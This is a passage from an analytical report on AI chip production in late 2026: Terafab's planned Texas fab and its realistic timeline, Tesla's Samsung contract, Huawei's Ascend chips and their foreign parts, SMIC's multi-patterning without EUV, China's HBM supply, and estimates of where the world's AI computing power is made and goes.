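With enough money, Terafab can put up a building fairly quickly, but a fab for 14A also needs ASML's EUV lithography machines. ASML builds them to order, and customers commonly wait a year or more. The Texas Comptroller's *Recommendation for Approval for Limitation on Taxable Value of Property* (2026) cites a report that ASML's chief executive had spoken to Musk and found him "very serious" about the fab. Terafab has since reportedly ordered machines. If so, it is waiting for them behind or alongside TSMC, Intel, Samsung and the memory makers.

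One of Terafab's stated aims is a "domestically controlled semiconductor ecosystem". The fab would be American-owned and located in the US, but it would depend on Dutch and Japanese equipment, so its chips wouldn't be sovereign in the strict sense.

According to Tom's Hardware, the Intel licence gives Terafab a process that it might otherwise have needed a decade to develop. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, took a similar route in 2014, when it licensed Samsung's 14nm process after failing to finish its own. By 2016, AMD was selling graphics cards with the resulting chips. But GlobalFoundries already had a working fab and thousands of experienced staff, which Terafab lacks. Intel also has yet to finish 14A.

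A licence also can't replace people who know how to run the process. Shilov (2026) reports in *Tesla hires 17-year Intel veteran responsible for billion-dollar fab startups* that Tesla's first prominent recruit was Gary Jiang, who had worked at Intel for 17 years. Jiang oversaw tool installation and the production ramp-up for 18A. Terafab will need many more engineers like him, and Intel needs the same people for its own fabs.

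Yield improves mainly through practice. Engineers process wafers, trace defects to particular machines or steps, fix the causes and process more. An experienced foundry can apply lessons from older fabs to a new one, while Terafab would have a new team learning a new process in a new building. Smaller dies would also raise yield, and chips for robots and cars can be smaller than Nvidia's largest GPUs.

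Memory may be harder still, because 14A is a logic process and Intel's licence doesn't give Terafab a way to make HBM. Tesla plans to use stacked HBM in D3, the next chip in its Dojo line, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding*. Unless Terafab finds a partner or develops its own memory process, it would have to buy HBM for such chips from the same three suppliers as everyone else.

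### How realistic are the dates?

*Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026) gives a 2027 target for test chips and a 2028 timeline for the project. The article is a weak source because it appeared on a general-interest website, Creative Loafing Charlotte, but the 2028 date matches the state filing, which has phase one construction ending that year. Any test chips in 2027 would presumably come from the Austin research fab.

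Experienced companies have taken much longer to bring new American fabs into production:

| Fab | Construction began | In production | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's first Phoenix fab | April 2021 | Late 2024 | About 3½ years |
| TSMC's second Phoenix fab | Late 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 (target) | Nearly 5 years |
| Intel's Fab 52, Arizona | September 2021 | October 2025 | About 4 years |
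| Terafab, phase one | Late 2026 | 2028 (reported timeline) | About 2 years |

At the pace of the first three, Terafab would start volume production between mid-2030 and late 2031. The comparison may be a little unfair, because established chipmakers sometimes delay a fab when demand is weak, and Musk's companies say they need the chips urgently. But TSMC and Intel had trained staff and older fabs to learn from. A few working wafers from Austin in 2027 seem possible, but volume production in Grimes County in 2028 would be extraordinarily fast for a company that has never made an advanced chip.

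Even 2030 might be late for Musk's purposes, since he predicted in January 2026 that the shortage would begin in 2029 or 2030. In the schedule of taxable property that SpaceX filed, the second phase reaches its highest value in 2032 and the fourth in 2037, according to capefearadvisors.

### The case for Terafab and the objections

The best argument for Terafab is that Musk's companies can't get enough chips elsewhere. Mujtaba reports in *Elon Musk Tells TSMC's CEO That Terafab Wouldn't Exist* that Musk said he started the project because TSMC couldn't meet his demand, and that Tesla and SpaceX would remain TSMC customers. TSMC's shortages in 2026 make his explanation believable. A new foundry normally has to persuade customers to trust an unproven fab, but Terafab would have buyers from the first day.

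The project also has money and a motivated partner. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, more than four times the cost of phase one, and Intel badly needs outside customers for its manufacturing business. If Musk's team couldn't run the fab well, Intel or TSMC could probably still use a finished cleanroom in Texas.

Brad Gastwirth, an analyst at the supply chain company Circular Technology, objected in April that Terafab had given no timeline for high-volume production, no cost per wafer and no guidance on yield (SemiWiki). The later filings included a construction schedule and a budget, but not wafer costs or yields, which will determine whether the chips are cheaper than TSMC's. Fortune (2026) notes that Musk has no background in chipmaking and a history of missing his own deadlines.

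Electrek (2026) called Terafab "a capacity deal dressed up as a Tesla moonshot", in which Intel would provide everything that makes a fab work and Musk's companies would provide demand and money. Tan's statement in October that Musk's team is now due to run the plant contradicts part of this account. That arrangement strengthens the claim that Terafab is an in-house project, but it also makes the project riskier.

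Another commentator on SemiWiki argued that designing a complex AI chip takes longer than building the fab for it. If so, Musk could order early and let TSMC or Intel expand. The argument is doubtful, because the Arizona fabs took three and a half years or more, while Google has released a new TPU generation roughly once a year. The commentator argued more persuasively that Musk will have to invest heavily in suppliers to get enough chips, since any fab depends on its suppliers.

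Money could also become a problem after phase one. SpaceX lost $541 million in its first quarter as a public company, according to Hong, and it is also paying for data centres and satellites. Another risk is that Terafab's only customers are Musk's companies. If Optimus or the orbital data centres sell poorly, Terafab will have no outside orders to fill with its expensive machines.

### Tesla's contract with Samsung

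Tesla already has a simpler way to get chips from Texas. In July 2025 it agreed to pay Samsung $16.5 billion to make its AI6 chip, mainly for cars and robots, at Samsung's new fab in Taylor, near Austin. The contract runs to the end of 2033. The chip will be in-house because Tesla designs it and domestic because it will be made in the US, but Samsung, a South Korean company, will own the fab. The contract to buy these chips is worth about as much as the first phase of Terafab is due to cost.

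The Taylor fab has also been delayed. Samsung announced it in November 2021 and began construction in 2022, with production due in the second half of 2024. It later moved the opening to 2026, reportedly because it had too few customers. Tesla's order helped to solve that problem. If the fab meets the revised schedule, Samsung, one of the world's most experienced chipmakers, would still have taken about four years from the start of construction to production.

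Tesla plans to have both TSMC in Arizona and Samsung in Texas make its earlier AI5 chip, according to 42how's *Tesla's AI Advancements*. This gives Tesla a second source but requires a second layout. Musk said in October 2025 that Tesla would deliberately order more AI5 chips than it needed (Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*). By the spring of 2026, Tesla had taped out AI5 (sent the finished design for manufacture) and was designing AI6, according to a transcript from Equibles.

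In November 2026 Tesla renamed its AI4, AI5 and AI6 chips SI4, SI5 and SI6, with "SI" standing for "super intelligence". The AI6 in Samsung's contract is therefore the SI6 on Tesla's new roadmap. Tesla expects it to have 80 times the computing performance of SI4.

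## China's AI chips: where the parts come from and what runs on them

Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, designs the Ascend line, the best-selling Chinese AI chips. The sources of the chips' logic dies and memory have changed from one generation to the next, and some of the Ascends Huawei is making in 2026 still contain foreign parts.

### The Ascend 910C

Huawei designed the Ascend 910C, its leading AI chip in 2025. The chip's most valuable parts are its two logic dies and 128 gigabytes of HBM. According to Epoch AI, a teardown found that the dies came from Taiwan's TSMC and the memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix.

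*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), a SemiAnalysis analysis, estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls. The older 910B uses one of these dies and the 910C uses two, so the stock was enough for at most about 1.45 million 910Cs. SMIC was also making Ascend dies, so a teardown of one chip can't establish how many 910Cs contain TSMC dies. But Patel and colleagues think Huawei would have produced far fewer Ascends in 2024 and 2025 without the TSMC dies. In September 2025 they expected the stock to run out within nine months.

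China also stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before US restrictions took full effect at the end of December 2024. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the final month. A 910C needs eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million chips.

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000 for the year. Chinese memory makers produced very little HBM before 2026, so nearly all of these chips must have used foreign HBM, whichever foundry made the dies.

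### The Ascend 950

Huawei relies much more on SMIC for the Ascend 950, its flagship for 2026. The new chip still has two logic dies, but each is about 400 square millimetres instead of 665. The simple yield formula gives an idea of how much this helps. If SMIC's process had 0.2 fatal defects per square centimetre (an illustrative figure), the yields would be:

- 665 mm²: exp(−6.65 × 0.2) ≈ 26%
- 400 mm²: exp(−4 × 0.2) ≈ 45%

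A wafer has room for roughly 80 of the larger dies, of which about 21 would work, enough for 10 chips. It has room for roughly 143 of the smaller dies, of which about 64 would work, enough for 32 chips. Part of the gain comes from putting less silicon in each chip, but the total area of working silicon also rises by about 80%.

TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also argues that small dies and advanced packaging could give Chinese designers reasonable yields and large volumes. The drawback is a weaker chip. The 950 performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or about half an H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's totals for 2026 imply a higher rating, about 0.8, for the older 910C. The two ratings aren't strictly comparable, because the 910C has no built-in support for 8-bit arithmetic and Epoch AI rates it on 16-bit numbers.

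The 950 comes in two versions with the same logic dies but different memory. Like Amazon with its Trainium3SR system, Huawei has divided inference between two chips:

| Chip | Memory | Memory speed | Intended use | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 128 GB of HBM | 3.2 TB/s | General | Main chip in 2025, continuing in 2026 |
| 950PR | 128 GB, probably not HBM | 1.6 TB/s | Prefill (processing the prompt) | In volume since early 2026 |
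| 950DT | 144 GB or 96 GB of HBM | 4 TB/s | Decode (producing the answer) | Due in the fourth quarter of 2026 |

Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is similar to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones. A purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM. LPDDR is slower, but Chinese factories can make it in large quantities, and prefill depends less on memory speed than decode does. Huawei can therefore save its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

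Huawei says it designs its own memory for the 950. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) notes that the company has given few details about production. Epoch AI expects Huawei to get most of this memory from Chinese suppliers.

### How SMIC manages without EUV

SMIC can't buy EUV machines. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, describe a SemiAnalysis teardown of the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor that SMIC makes on its most advanced process, N+3. Epoch AI lists the same process for the Ascend 950, so the phone chip also indicates what SMIC can print for AI chips. N+3 fits 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, an older 7nm-class process that does use EUV.

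SMIC gets this density partly through multi-patterning, which makes lines closer together than its DUV machines can print them. The teardown suggests how this works for the fins, the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors:

1. The lithography machine prints lines 128 nanometres apart.
2. The fab coats the sides of each line with a thin film, then removes the line itself. Two thinner lines remain in its place, so the spacing is now 64 nanometres.
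3. The fab repeats the trick and ends up with lines 32 nanometres apart.

SMIC appears to use the same fourfold patterning for the lowest layer of wiring, where the lines are 32.5 nanometres apart. On N6 the lines are about 40 nanometres apart, so twofold patterning is enough.

The rest of the density comes from a tighter layout. Each transistor has only two fins, and its electrical contact sits over the active part of the gate instead of to one side. The basic logic cells are 228 nanometres high on N+3 and 240 on N6. The spacing between gates is the same, so the shorter cell accounts for all of N+3's 5% density advantage over N6.

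Every extra patterning step adds expense and machine time, and each has to line up almost perfectly with the one before. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that N+3 does not match N6 on cost or maturity. Density is also a poor guide to efficiency. Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work than the fastest core in the Kirin 9030 and uses 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for the Kirin core. Some of this difference comes from Apple's newer TSMC process and some from core design.

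The teardown also found that the tightest wiring on N+3 is about 10% closer together than the tightest wiring in Intel's Panther Lake, which Intel makes on 18A, although 18A is the denser process overall. Ahmad and Wagner themselves call this comparison cherry-picked. Intel has moved the power wiring to the back of the wafer, so it doesn't need to pack the wires on the front as tightly.

It's harder to tell how well N+3 works for large dies. The Kirin 9030 is only about 140 square millimetres. If a slightly smaller Kirin had a yield of 70%, as Epoch AI assumes in an example, an Ascend 950 die would have a yield of about 35% at the same defect density. Phones on sale show that SMIC can make small chips in volume, but they are weak evidence of the cost of its AI chips.

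SMIC probably has enough wafers for Huawei's AI chips. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 include 1.07 million Ascend 950s. Even at a yield of 45%, and with a fifth of the packages failing, Huawei would need about 3,500 wafers a month for them. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month by 2026, though they thought most would go to other products such as phone processors. More capacity may come from Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, because SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to it at the government's direction. Huawei is also building its own fabs.

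### Foreign tools in Chinese fabs

China has replaced some foreign inputs better than others. Huawei has lost access to Synopsys and Cadence software, yet it has designed several generations of phone processors with Chinese tools. Ahmad and Wagner don't think these tools replace everything the American companies offer, but the tools are good enough for chips that Huawei sells in large numbers.

Lithography is much further behind. SMIC's multi-patterning depends on foreign DUV machines. Patel and colleagues noted in 2025 that ASML could still sell China its NXT:1980 model, which can make 7nm-class chips, and could even deliver it to some SMIC sites. Huawei has set up a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign equipment, but Epoch AI doubts that China will produce its own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

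SMIC, a Chinese company, makes the logic dies for the Ascend 950 in China, so they are domestic by both location and ownership. Blackwell dies from TSMC's Arizona fab are domestic to the US only by location, since TSMC is Taiwanese. The Ascend dies aren't sovereign in the strict sense, though, because SMIC still depends on ASML and other foreign toolmakers.

SMIC also has limited room to improve. Ahmad and Wagner think a future N+4 process could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, similar to TSMC's N5, but would need fourfold patterning on more layers. They think an N+5 process could reach about 164 million, but would need contacts on the back of the wafer. They consider each change needed for N+4 plausible, but expect the combination to be slower, costlier and riskier than SMIC's previous step.

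### China's high-bandwidth memory

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is already competitive in ordinary memory. SemiAnalysis found CXMT's LPDDR memory in some of the Kirin 9030 packages it examined and Samsung's in others. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is harder to make because the memory chips must be stacked and wired together vertically. Epoch AI puts China's HBM two generations behind the best.

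CXMT is expanding quickly, though. SemiAnalysis estimates that it was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will be starting 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that XMC, a smaller Chinese company, makes a tenth as much. Epoch AI also assumes that it takes five months to get from starting a memory wafer to finishing an AI chip, so wafers that CXMT starts after the summer of 2026 will mostly end up in chips finished in 2027.

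Like SMIC, CXMT uses foreign equipment. It stockpiled tools in 2024, expecting the United States to blacklist it. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that the United States still hadn't done so and that Japanese suppliers could sell CXMT the equipment for making the vertical wires. With Chinese HBM, China would no longer need Samsung and SK Hynix, but it would still depend on foreign toolmakers.

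Huawei also has to share CXMT's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with other Chinese chip designers. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and Biren make more chips.

### The memory in 2026's Ascends

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, with a combined computing power equal to less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The estimate is built up from the memory available for each version:

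| Chip | Source of memory | Units | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Memory similar to LPDDR, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 50% |
| 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 29% |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 16% |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 5% |

If this is right, about two thirds of the chips have Chinese memory, but only 16% have Chinese HBM. Chips with foreign memory make up a third of the total by number but about 43% by computing power, because the 910C is rated higher.

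The 750,000 figure comes from a Tom's Hardware report on Huawei's plans, and CXMT's role as the supplier is an inference. The estimate of smuggled memory is the weakest of these figures. Epoch AI derived it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls it highly speculative. The total has more support, because the *Wall Street Journal* also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends.

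Shipments in the first half of the year are consistent with that total. The market research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in China between January and June, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, over 60% more than in the first. It seems to have managed a similar increase in 2025, when IDC counted just over 300,000 in the first half and Epoch AI estimated 800,000 for the whole year.

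### The forecast that production would fall

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than in 2025, assuming no smuggling. They expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025 and CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026. That would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, although SMIC could have supplied the logic dies for more than 5 million.

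Instead, production appears to have nearly doubled, mainly because of the 950PR. Patel and colleagues had considered slower kinds of memory but dismissed them as unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference. Huawei avoided this problem by designing the 950PR for the part of inference that least needs fast memory.

The foreign HBM also lasted longer than expected. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. From its estimates of production and packaging losses, it calculates that Huawei had used about 7.6 million by the end of 2025. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Huawei had used smuggled memory in place of some of the stockpile in 2025, which saved enough for another 150,000.

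But Patel and colleagues correctly identified HBM as the bottleneck. Excluding the 950PR, Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is 750,000 chips, slightly below 800,000 in 2025. So the number of Ascends with HBM probably fell, though by much less than they predicted. Their forecast for chips with Chinese HBM was also close to Epoch AI's 240,000, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because Epoch AI used SemiAnalysis' own estimates of CXMT's capacity.

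The predicted shortage could still come in 2027. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026. Huawei will then need another source of memory for the equivalent of 430,000 910Cs a year. CXMT's planned sixfold increase in HBM wafers could cover that if its yields are good enough.

### The Ascend 960

Huawei announced in September 2026 that its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, would arrive early. It will perform 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, twice as many as the 950, and should be ready in the first quarter of 2027, according to *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026). That speed would make it one H100-equivalent. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) describes the 960DT as the training version and puts it three quarters ahead of schedule. The 960PR is due in the third quarter of 2027.

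Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 on N+3, the same process as the 950. Huawei would then have to get most of the extra performance from larger dies or more of them. Each chip would use more silicon and be harder to package, so an earlier launch date doesn't mean Huawei can make the chip in large numbers. Peddie reports that Huawei admitted it can't keep up with demand. The Straits Times reports that the company has also raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and told customers that components are scarce.

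Huawei gave one figure for chips already in use, but news reports disagree about which product it refers to. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that customers have installed more than 1,000 Ascend 910C "supernodes", which are groups of chips linked by a very fast shared network. 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布！新款AI芯片将提前9个月推出*, attributes the figure to the 950 instead.

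The 910C is the more believable answer. Huawei's standard 910C supernode has 384 chips, so a thousand supernodes would contain 384,000. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had made about 610,000 of these chips by the end of 2025. The 950 supernode that Huawei displayed in July had 1,024 chips, so a thousand of those would need about a million 950s, nearly as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in all of 2026.

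### Does Huawei outsell Nvidia in China?

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said in September 2026 that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China. The company conceded that Nvidia's share was hard to measure, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). IDC's figures for the first half of the year still had Nvidia ahead:

| Designer | Chips shipped in China, January–June 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
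| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | about 140,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | about 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | about 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | about 60,000 | 3% |
| Others | about 380,000 | 19% |

The approximate numbers are calculated from the shares. Xu and IDC could both be right, because Huawei may have moved ahead over the summer. Nvidia's shipments had fallen by 44% in a year, while Huawei's had grown by up to 90%. Nvidia's decline is undisputed. AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang said its share had once been about 95%.

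凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it counted or whether they included the advanced B200 and B300. Any comparison of computing power depends on the product mix. If all 678,000 chips had been H200s, they would have equalled 678,000 H100s, but the same number of B200s would have equalled more than 1.5 million.

TrendForce gives Chinese companies a larger share than IDC does. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports TrendForce's forecast for China's AI server market in 2026: 21% for foreign suppliers, 56% for Chinese chip suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon, and 23% for chips that Chinese internet companies design themselves. Some of the difference may arise because TrendForce counts servers instead of chips and covers the whole year.

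Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin are the closest Chinese equivalents of Google's TPU programme, since both belong to internet companies that run large data centres. Cambricon is a specialist chip designer that sells to other companies. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that its chip was popular with Chinese companies, especially ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

All these market shares are based on who designed the chip. A 910C with TSMC dies and Samsung memory counts as Chinese in IDC's table, just as a TPU made in Taiwan counts as Google's. A 60% or 80% share for Chinese chips is therefore good evidence that Nvidia has lost customers, but weak evidence of what Chinese factories can make.

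The same ambiguity affects government targets. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) describes a draft plan for a national network, projected for 2028, in which 80% of the chips would be domestic. By TrendForce's measure, Chinese designs will already have 79% of the market in 2026, so the 80% target looks achievable if "domestic" refers to design.

The number of chips is a bigger problem. If half of the $295 billion went on chips, and 80% of that on Chinese ones at $20,000 each (the price Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT), the money would buy 5.9 million chips, almost four times Huawei's estimated output in 2026. Other Chinese designers would supply some of them, and production should grow. But the plan is still a draft, and James also warns that limited chip production could delay it.

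### Running models on Chinese chips

Chinese companies increasingly use domestic chips for inference, which means running a trained model. Inference is easier than training for a new type of chip. A company can run the model on many separate groups of chips, each answering different users, so if one group is slow or fails, the others keep working. The company can also choose a few models and spend months adapting its software to the hardware.

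The most prominent example is DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer whose V4 model supports Huawei's Ascend chips. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models. That is half of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Because other customers are also waiting, DeepSeek may not get all of its chips until well into 2027.

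Huawei's large supernodes suit some of this work. Many recent models consist of numerous "experts", only a few of which process each token. Spreading the experts over hundreds of chips gives the model more total memory and reduces the work each chip does. The messages between chips are frequent but tiny, so weak connections matter less.

The performance of Huawei's planned Atlas 950 supernodes, with up to 8,192 chips each, is harder to judge. Distant chips share parts of the network, so performance depends on where the software places the work. Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to tell how well the network performs when all the chips are busy.

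### Training models on Chinese chips

Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, usually uses tens of thousands of chips working on the same calculation. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so a slow connection or a software fault can hold up all of them. This makes training a harder test of a chip's software and network than inference is.

According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI sees this as a sign of how immature Huawei's CANN software is compared with Nvidia's CUDA. Patel and colleagues also reported that using Huawei chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model.

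Huawei's Ascend chips can do some kinds of training. DIGITIMES reports that in September 2025 Huawei and Zhejiang University introduced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which they had trained on 1,000 Ascend chips. But this was a modified version of DeepSeek's R1, and modifying a finished model takes far less computing power than training one from scratch. Huawei also trains its own Pangu models on Ascend chips, but it now develops the models mainly to improve its products.

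As of early December 2026, there seems to be no well-documented case of a frontier model trained from scratch entirely on Chinese chips. The Straits Times reported in September that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still relied largely on Nvidia for training but used more domestic chips to run the trained models. Li (2026) draws the same distinction in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. V4's support for Ascend chips is therefore not evidence that DeepSeek trained the model on them.

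According to 李, Huawei claims that its UnifiedBus network raises the share of the chips' rated arithmetic capacity that goes into useful training work from 20% to 35% in a cluster of 100,000 chips. The same chips would then do 75% more useful work, equivalent to adding 75,000 chips at the old efficiency. This is Huawei's own figure, and a completed frontier training run would be much stronger evidence.

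The software is improving too. The 950 supports a programming style similar to CUDA's, which should make it easier to adapt programs written for Nvidia chips. Huawei says the CANN community now has more than 5,000 active developers a month and that 61% of its developers work outside the company. If leading Chinese developers train more of their models on Ascends, they will find faults that Huawei can fix, but they still prefer Nvidia chips when they can get them.

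## How much AI computing power is made outside Taiwan

Even on a generous count, China makes only about 7% of the world's new AI computing power in 2026. TSMC's fab in Arizona may make the dies for a larger share, but it sends them to Taiwan for packaging. Nearly all the rest comes from TSMC's plants in Taiwan. No company or government publishes these shares, so they are based on estimates of how many chips the designers sell, who buys them and which borders they cross.

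### Sales, owners and imports

For AMD and Nvidia, You and colleagues estimate sales from money:

chips sold = revenue from AI chips ÷ average price

AMD publishes neither number. It reports only the combined revenue of its data centre business, which sells both AI chips and server CPUs and took in $4.34 billion in the third quarter of 2025. An estimate by You and colleagues puts the AI part at $1.5 billion to $2.3 billion. If AMD had sold only its MI350X, at $22,000 to $25,000 each, it would have sold 60,000 to 105,000 chips. Their reported figure is the median of many runs of this calculation, each using different values from such ranges. The figures for Nvidia are more certain because the company has disclosed more about its total sales.

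Amazon uses Trainium in its own data centres, so You et al. base their estimate on those data centres instead. They count about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips at two campuses and assume that this is roughly half of all Trainium2s in use, which gives a total of 2 to 3 million by the end of 2025. Amazon had said only that it had installed more than a million.

For Huawei, You et al. rely on other analysts, who disagree widely. SemiAnalysis expected 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while the US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000. You et al. suspect that the lower figure covers only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. If so, much of the fourfold gap comes from different definitions of a Chinese chip.

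Epoch AI estimates ownership by dividing these sales among buyers, using company disclosures, capital spending and studies of large data centres. By this estimate, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Any error in the sales figures also affects the ownership estimate, and an American owner may keep its chips in another country.

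Customs records are a better guide to location. TSMC packages almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most of them show up in trade data when they leave. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share was about 18% by number of chips, but its chips are weaker on average.

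These percentages measure where chips go, not where companies make them. A GPU that TSMC makes and packages in Taiwan counts towards the American 72% once it reaches Texas. Chmura, an economics consultancy, reports that 94% of American GPU imports came from Taiwan as of January 2026, which is closer to a measure of production. Marketplace's *Semiconductor imports and exports have been rising all year* (2026) puts the American share of world chip production at about 10%, but that figure covers every kind of chip, including the cheap ones in cars and appliances.

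### Errors in the customs data

The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* uses three customs codes for servers, processors and parts. These codes include some goods unrelated to AI and miss some AI goods.

Countries also file the same goods under different codes. In July 2025 the United States recorded $8.9 billion of imports from Taiwan under one of the three codes, while Taiwan recorded $3.9 billion of exports to the United States under the same code. Across all three codes, the United States recorded $12.9 billion and Taiwan $13.3 billion, so most of that month's gap came from classification. In December 2023, however, Taiwan's total for the three codes was more than twice the American total.

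Smuggling causes larger errors. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. If the estimate of the other two thirds is right, China's total could be anywhere between 1.6 million and 2.9 million. Epoch AI notes that the estimate also leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

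A list of known AI supercomputers provides a rough check on the customs data. By the Federal Reserve's figures for July 2025, the United States had 69% of the listed capacity and China 18%. The American share is close to the customs figure, but China's is almost twice as high. The list covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's capacity and isn't a random sample, so it can't show which figure for China is more accurate.

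### Huawei and Nvidia in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that the 1.5 million Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's 5.9 million chips. Huawei's total computing power would therefore be 3.8% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei. Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips, and its average chip would have about 15% of the computing power of Nvidia's (0.59 H100-equivalents against 3.9).

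These figures use the chips' rated speeds. The real gap is probably wider because Huawei's software is less mature, though Huawei's strength in memory narrows it for some work. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, Huawei's 950DT costs about half as much as Nvidia's B300 and has half the memory bandwidth, so the two chips offer about the same bandwidth per dollar.

### Projections to 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028 if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, the 2026 figure is about 0.5%, so the percentage would roughly double by 2028. The 3.8% figure for 2026 is not comparable because it also includes chips with stockpiled, smuggled or slower memory.

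Epoch AI splits the gap into two factors:

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM

This gives about 200 for 2026 (73 × 2.7) and about 100 for 2028 (11 × 9). Huawei's memory supply improves a great deal, but Nvidia moves to chips that do much more arithmetic per gigabyte.

The projection for 2028 is about 1 million H100-equivalents for Huawei and nearly 100 million for Nvidia. It depends on several assumptions:

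- CXMT expands as fast as SemiAnalysis forecasts, and Huawei gets 65% of its HBM.
- Nvidia gets 44% of the world's HBM, down from 52% in 2026.
- Nvidia's main chip in 2028, the Rubin Ultra, has 256 gigabytes of memory.

The last assumption is especially uncertain. Early reports gave the Rubin Ultra a terabyte of memory, while more recent ones mention versions with as little as 192 gigabytes. If each chip needed four times as much memory, the same supply would make only a quarter as many chips. Even so, Epoch AI thinks Nvidia's output would be more than 20 times Huawei's at the extremes of its estimates. Huawei would do better if output were measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic, with 3.2% of Nvidia's total in 2028.

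Huawei could also use other memory, as it did in 2026. Another 750,000 chips like the 950PR would add about 375,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.4% of Nvidia's projected output. Huawei would have to smuggle in an implausible amount of memory to come close to Nvidia's output. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese factories in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

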